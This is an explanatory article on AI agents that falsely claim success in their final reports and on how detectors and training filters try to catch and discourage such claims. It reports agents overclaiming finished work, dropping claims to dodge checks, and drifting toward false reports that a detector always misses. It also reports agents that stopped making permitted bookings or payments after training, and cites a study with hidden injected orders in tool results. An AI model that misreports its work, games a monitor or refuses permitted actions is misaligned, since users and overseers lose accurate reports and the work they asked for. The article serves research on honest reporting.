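Without the extra honest reports, the detector would have to catch more than 86% of false successes just to stop the growth.

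### Checking each claim against the record

One way to find false claims is to compare the agent's report with the record of its work. Yang and colleagues built a tool for this, FaithDetector, on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It gets the full report and the session up to that point, but not the user's later complaints. On the twelve-callers session, such a check would work as follows:

1. Split the report into claims that the record can confirm or contradict. "Done, all tests pass" makes two: the agent updated every caller, and the tests pass.
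2. Find the relevant records, here the search with twelve hits, the eight edits and the test run.
3. Ask whether the records support the whole claim. They must concern the right file and version, and cover all the required work and conditions.
4. Label each claim faithful or unfaithful, and give the evidence and the reason.

In this example, the claim "Done" fails the check and the claim about the tests passes. In the honest version, the record supports "eight updated", "three tested" and "four remain", so the report passes even though the task failed. A filter that checks only the outcome would reject that report.

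Yang and colleagues tested FaithDetector on their own labelled set of 2,356 claims from 409 SWE-chat reports. As a baseline, they gave GPT-6 Astra the same material and simply asked it to find any unfaithful claims.

| Measure | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 87.0% | 59.7% |
| Alarms that were correct | 90.9% | 78.8% |
| Faithful claims wrongly flagged | 2.2% | 4.2% |
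| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

An F1 score combines precision and recall, and macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for unfaithful and faithful claims. The advantage is about 13 points overall and 21 points on unfaithful claims alone.

If FaithDetector caught 87% of the false successes that the two-round filter accepts, their pass rate would fall from 70% to about 9%, just below the 10% for honest reports. With the baseline, it would fall to 28%, and the ratio of false successes to honest reports would still almost triple each round. But false successes that have already passed one filter may be harder to catch than the average false claim.

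A report with more claims is also more likely to trigger a false alarm. The test reports had about six labelled claims each. If false alarms were independent, a filter that rejected every report with a flagged claim would discard about 13% of completely truthful six-claim reports. In one false alarm, an agent said that an installation command had generated a file. The file had been absent before, the installation had succeeded, and creating the file is a normal side effect of the command. FaithDetector flagged the claim because the agent hadn't looked for the file afterwards.

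Yang and colleagues haven't tested the detector outside SWE-chat's public repositories, and they caution that their labels may share errors with it. They also don't report separate results for honest failure reports, so the detector's false-alarm rate on those is unknown. The detector also needs the tool output, which may be missing from a training record.

### Learning what false successes look like

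Advani's detectors learn which words or actions are typical of false successes, without checking any claim. The main one counts single words and word pairs, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and feeds the counts to XGBoost, a method that combines many small decision trees. It takes about a millisecond per session, compared with about four seconds for an LLM judge.

On tasks that were not in the training data, the detector distinguished false successes from true ones on tau2-bench with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.64 for the best LLM judge. Its AUROC on AppWorld was 0.95, but the AppWorld data contain only false successes and honest failures. The 0.95 therefore shows that the detector can use an agent's calls to the apps to distinguish these two kinds of failure, which the agent's status field already records. It doesn't show that the detector can find false successes among true ones.

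For tau2-bench, Advani reports how many false successes the detector finds when it flags a given share of sessions. If a developer discarded the flagged sessions, the reported precision implies these losses:

| Sessions discarded | False successes removed | True successes lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 51% | about 1.5% |
| 10% | 72% | about 5% |
| 20% | 89% | about 15% |

A developer with plenty of sessions might accept the losses in the last row, unless the lost successes are mostly of one kind, such as unusual or difficult tasks. These figures cover only true and false successes. Advani left honest failures out of the detector's tau2-bench training and doesn't report how often it flags them, so the developer can't tell whether the detector meets the second requirement.

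The detector also depends on the vocabulary of its domain. When Advani trained detectors on airline tasks and tested them on retail tasks, or the reverse, the AUROC fell to between 0.66 and 0.70. Telecom had too few false successes for a reliable test. Adding 100 labelled examples of each kind from the new domain raised the AUROC of a simpler linear detector to 0.83 but lowered that of XGBoost to 0.54. Detectors trained on agents from 2024 scored 0.73 on newer agents. A developer would therefore need new labels as tasks and models change.

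### What stricter filters have improved

Yang et al. and Advani measured how well detectors recognise false reports, but didn't train an agent on the sessions their detectors would accept. Three other projects trained agents on sessions chosen with stricter checks. Their results cover task success, the quality of the agents' work or compliance with rules, but not the honesty of the agents' reports.

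In *Cowork-Gym*, Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026) generated about 65,000 simulated office, coding and other work environments, in which a simulated user talks to the agent and edits shared files. Their filter compares the agent's success claims with the observed outcome and rejects sessions with "unsupported claims or unresolved failures". It also checks that the log is complete and uses a program and a language model to assess the result. A session with tool errors can still pass if the agent recovers and reaches a verified result.

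The filter accepted 24,732 of 77,729 sessions. After fine-tuning on a selection of these and then reinforcement learning, three models scored 4.1 to 8.7 points higher on average across six benchmarks. These gains are in task scores and reflect the whole training process. Zou and colleagues' comparisons of training methods didn't isolate the claims rule, so its contribution is unknown. The rule addresses the first requirement directly, but its second half appears to exclude honest failure reports as well. If the filter worked perfectly, the sessions used to train the successor would include no final failures, and so no examples of how to report one.

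In *ClawTrack* (2026), Wu, Zhu and colleagues selected sessions by how well the agent had worked. A language model scored each turn by the formula

turn score = goal alignment × (0.4 × efficiency + 0.4 × use of information + 0.2 × verification of results).

Starting with about 20,000 sessions, researchers fine-tuned models on either 5,000 random sessions with correct outcomes or the 5,000 with the best average scores. They then gave each model three attempts at each of 229 tasks. Pass@3 counts a task as passed if at least one attempt passes.

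| Model size (parameters) | Pass@3, random correct sessions | Pass@3, best-scored sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 14 billion | 34 | 44 |
| 30 billion | 57 | 73 |
| 80 billion | 67 | 86 |

This comparison is partly circular, because an attempt passes only if it also gets a sufficient score from the same kind of grader. The average task score, which doesn't include that grader's score, also rose by 0.08 to 0.09, so the selection probably improved the work. But both training sets exclude failures, whether the agent reported them honestly or not. A high score also doesn't guarantee that the agent checked its work, since a session with full marks for everything except verification would score 0.8, and Wu and colleagues required only 0.65.

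Stricter acceptance rules may also change little, as *Policy-Verified Self-Training* (Yu, 2026) found for policy compliance. In simulated banking, travel and office tasks, hidden text in the tool results contained orders for the agent. A program checked each tool call against a written policy, which might, for example, allow payments only to known recipients. Yu trained an 8-billion-parameter model in several ways and counted the sessions in which it attempted a forbidden action.

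| Training | Sessions with a violation |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Imitate successful sessions | 30.8% |
| Imitate successful sessions without violations | 28.8% |
| Then prefer those to failures without violations | 31.9% |
| Then prefer those to a mix of failures, 55% with violations | 20.2% |
| Then prefer those to sessions with violations | 10.3% |

The stricter filter improved the result by only two points because just 71 of the 570 successful sessions in the training data contained a violation. Negative examples produced a much larger improvement. In the last three rows, training used pairs of sessions for the same task and made the preferred session more probable relative to the rejected one. All three rows used the same kind of preferred session, so the benefit depended on what was wrong with the rejected ones.

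Yu's result suggests a limit on what a claims rule can do. A filter that verifies the end state already rejects failed work, so adding the rule removes only overclaims about work that succeeded. Fine-tuning on the remaining sessions never directly discourages the agent from writing "Done" after updating only eight of twelve callers. To discourage this directly, the developer would have to use the false claim of success as a negative example.

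### Keeping honest failures as training examples

Keeping only successful sessions can also make agents worse at the work itself. *Terminal Agents* (Bin, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through a command line, notes that this filtering can remove the misdiagnoses, rollbacks and repairs from which an agent could learn to recover. The survey discusses recovery, but the same filter also removes honest accounts of what went wrong.

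A developer can't simply accept every honest failure, because the agent might learn to stop early and say so. By the selection formula, the ratio of honest failures to true successes changes by a_h / a_s per round. With pass rates of 50% and 95%, it roughly halves on tasks that the agent can sometimes do. If the filter accepted every truthful report regardless of the outcome, it would no longer favour finishing the job over admitting that it was unfinished. The pass rates should therefore satisfy

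a_f < a_h < a_s.

Even then, fine-tuning on an honest failure teaches the model to imitate the failed work as well as the report. In the example with both repairs, honest failures make up 17% of accepted sessions, up from 3% under the original filter. A developer could reduce this problem by training only on the final report in those sessions. Zou and colleagues already train only on the agent's own messages and tool calls, so this would be a further restriction of the same kind.

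The developer could also use preference training, pairing the same eight edits and three tests with two endings and training the model to prefer "four remain" to "Done". The two versions would differ only in the honesty of the report. Yu's results make this promising, but a program can recognise a forbidden payment from the call and the preceding conversation, whereas judging whether "Done" is true may require checking the entire job.

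For reinforcement learning, Yang and colleagues propose scoring the report separately from the task. Earlier, an evaluator who read only the final message rated "Done" at 0.88 and the honest report at 0.40, a gap of 0.48. Suppose an unflagged report earns an extra reward w, and the detector flags 87% of false reports and 13% of honest ones. Honesty then pays better on average if

w × (0.87 − 0.13) > 0.48,

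which means that w must exceed about 0.65. If the task score comes from hidden tests that ignore the report, there is no gap to overcome, and even a small w would favour honesty. OpenAI's reward for admitting failure on impossible tasks has a similar aim, but it used purpose-built tasks instead of users' sessions. Yang and colleagues haven't tested whether separate scoring makes reports more faithful or reduces progress on tasks.

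### Agents that hedge or give up

Yang and colleagues warn that rewarding only the absence of false claims favours omission, because an agent can avoid false claims by claiming less. In one of their cases, an agent said it had added a tooltip in seven places, but it had missed one button. An accurate correction would list the places it did update and name the button it missed. Dropping the whole claim would also pass a check for false claims, but the user would learn less.

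False alarms add to this pressure. At FaithDetector's false-alarm rate, and again assuming independent errors, a truthful report with one claim passes 98% of the time, and one with six claims passes 87% of the time. Each round of filtering would therefore favour the shorter report by about 12%. Yang and colleagues suggest testing an evaluator on overstated, accurate and over-hedged reports of the same work. All three should get the same task score, but only the accurate one should get full marks for reporting.

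Yu observed agents avoiding actions. In a simulated airline service, preference training produced an agent that never changed a booking or any other record in 60 conversations. It committed no violations. Because some tasks required no change, it still passed 31.7% of its attempts, compared with 40.0% for the model before this training. In the banking tasks, permitted payments fell from 24.4 to 2.2 per 100 sessions.

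According to Yu, an agent can learn when an action is permitted only if its training includes both permitted and forbidden uses of that action. Including both isn't always enough, since the agent stopped creating calendar events in the travel tasks although its training pool had 25 legitimate uses. Similarly, if the developer who pairs "four remain" with "Done" includes "Done" only as the rejected ending, the agent may stop saying it even when it has finished. The data therefore also need pairs in which the work is complete and "Done" is the better report.

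Mistakes in the checker make this worse. In 26 of the 71 successful sessions that Yu's checker marked as violations, the user had asked for the action it rejected, so these legitimate examples never reached the training set. Yu recommends running the checker on the untrained model's sessions first to find which legitimate actions it rejects.

### Successors that satisfy the detector

The calculation at the start assumed the detector misses 20% of false successes at random. It may instead miss the same kind every time, such as claims that sound cautious or concern files it can't inspect. If so, the first round removes every false claim the detector can catch and leaves only the kind it misses. From the second round on, the detector catches nothing, and the filter accepts false successes at the original rate of 70%.

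| Detector's misses | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 40% | 16% | 5% | 1% | under 1% | under 1% |
| Always the same kind | 40% | 16% | 21% | 27% | 34% | 42% |

Both rows show the overclaim rate among failures when honest reports pass at 50%. The two cases look identical after one round. From then on, a developer who evaluated the successor with the same detector would find no false claims, even as the actual share of failures with false claims rose above its starting level. An independent check of the finished work would reveal the difference.

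This can happen without any agent trying to fool the detector. Reinforcement learning could speed it up, because it rewards any new wording that passes. Yang and colleagues warn of this risk, and Advani says agents trained to evade detection would require additional defences, but they did not train agents against their detectors.

The rate rises again in the second row because the filter accepts undetected false claims (70%) more often than honest reports (50%). If it accepted at least 70% of honest reports, the ratio of undetected false claims to honest reports could not rise, even with the same flawed detector.
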